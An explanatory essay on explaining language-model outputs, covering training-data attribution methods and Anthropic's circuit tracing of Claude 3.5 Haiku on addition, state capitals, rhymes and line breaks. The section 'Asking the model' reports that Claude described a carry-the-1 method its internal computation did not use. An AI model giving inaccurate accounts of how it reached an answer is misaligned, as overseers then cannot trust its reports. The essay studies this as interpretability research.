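An identifier of 128 bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the model can't have produced the right one by luck or by a general method. The document explains why the output contains these characters rather than others, and from it the developer knows what to delete before training the next model. This is the best that explanation by training examples can do, and Davis's advice to look at the dataset is right here. But the document doesn't explain how the weights store the identifier, or why the model memorised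 this document and not millions of others.

The explanation gets weaker as the number of copies grows. A famous speech may appear on thousands of web pages, and removing any one of them would not change the output, just as removing (2, 4) did not change the line.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. A popular method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50 differently worded ones.

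The scoring causes some of the failure. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, but the methods average over the whole document. The gradient of the usual loss, −ln p, also shrinks in proportion to 1 − p. A token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99 therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of one at 0.5, even if it is the token that states the fact. When the model's builders changed the loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of the right documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. A plain search for matching words also did well throughout, because the invented names were distinctive.

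Rewording the question makes the search harder too. *DataDignity* (2026) tested ways of finding the source documents behind the answers of nine language models. Its best method recovered 77% of the sources within its top ten suggestions on plain questions, but 44% on obfuscated ones. The best existing method recovered 56% on plain questions.

Most of what a chatbot writes has no source in this sense. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that generated text may combine facts, style and structure in a way that matches no single training example.

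### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test for explanations based on a model's internal steps, because the training data explain little about how a model adds. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to many prompts, including 36 + 59.

The hidden units of a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to take part in several unrelated jobs. Researchers using a method called circuit tracing therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, which reproduces that part's internal activity using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a single prompt, the researchers then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. They removed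 the unimportant features, grouped the rest by meaning, and drew the result as a diagram called an attribution graph.

For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

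The last-digit path uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, like the one children learn at school. The model therefore uses both memory and a procedure, so asking whether it "memorised the answer" or "worked it out" presents a false choice.

The attribution graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Anthropic's researchers suppressed groups of features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, which is still in the nineties but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the rough sizes of the numbers, the last-digit path worked as before.

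However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The two paths are clearly real, but the account is too simple to predict every altered answer.

### The same step in a bibliography

A better test of an explanation is whether it holds for inputs that nobody considered when proposing it. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in some surprising contexts.

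One was a list of academic references that included volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and predicting its last digit means adding 9 and 6. Another was a table of astronomical measurements, in which a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and ended at minute 45.

The researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 in the journal example with those for 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The circuit connects the journal example to ordinary sums because they share a step. This connection would have been very hard to guess from the training data, since someone trying to explain a sum would have no reason to search bibliographies.

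### Asking the model

Asking Claude how it did the sum would be much easier. When Lindsey and colleagues asked, Claude answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

The attribution graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating its training text, where people describe the schoolbook method, but learned to add using whatever method training happened to produce.

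Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithful explanation. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is behaviourally faithful, since it gives 95, but not explanatorily faithful. Someone who relied on it would expect a fault in the model to produce 85, from a forgotten carry, and could not explain an answer of 98.

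### States, rhymes and failures

The method also worked on factual questions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered Austin. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

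A rhyming couplet gave a more surprising result. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for a different final word at that point, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Although the model outputs one token at a time, explaining the last word of the line requires looking at what the model computed several tokens earlier.

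These are cases where the method worked, but Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly, and the researchers can't interpret the part it misses. It also copies the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, from the original model without explaining them. In a broader check, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of suppressing the first feature. That is good enough for finding hypotheses, but researchers still need to test each one.

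### Where a line ends

Anthropic's study of line breaks, which Alexander used in his argument about next-token prediction, examines one small skill in more depth. Many documents in the training data have lines of a fixed width. Suppose the width is 50 characters, the current line has 44, and the next word is "explanation". The word has 11 letters and won't fit, so the right prediction is a line break. Claude receives the text as tokens, so it has to work out the character count and the line width.

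The network compares the character count with the line width by rotating curves, and a simple example on a circle shows why that helps. If each character takes up 6°, a count of 44 is at 264° and a width of 50 is at 300°. Rotating the count forward by 30°, or five characters, puts it at 294°, which is 6° short of the width, and the cosine of the difference is 0.99. The same rotation puts a count of 20 at 150°, and the cosine is −0.87. The cosine is high only when the end of the line is close, so the network can compare it with the length of the next word.

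### Which of these explanations are about fitting?

The full list of multiplications is the function f(x; θ) written out for one input. One could write such a list for a network with random weights, so this kind of explanation does not depend on training. The sum over training examples and the influence functions are the most detailed versions of the fitting account. They use only the examples, the loss and the updates, and they can explain a single output well when a few examples account for most of it, as with a memorised identifier.

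Training produced the two paths for 36 + 59, but knowing about them adds to the fitting account. Even a perfect ranking of every document that influenced the answer 95 wouldn't show that suppressing one group of features would change it to 98. The attribution graph also doesn't show which documents led the model to learn that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

Some researchers now want to connect the two kinds of explanation. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses what interpretability finds inside a model to improve the search for influential training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that tracing a model's behaviour to its data is distinctively good for explaining that behaviour, and that the most influential examples in a model's past aren't necessarily the ones to train it on next. A combined method might show whether Claude learned its table of one-digit sums mostly from arithmetic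 lessons, or partly from the bibliographies where it also uses the table.
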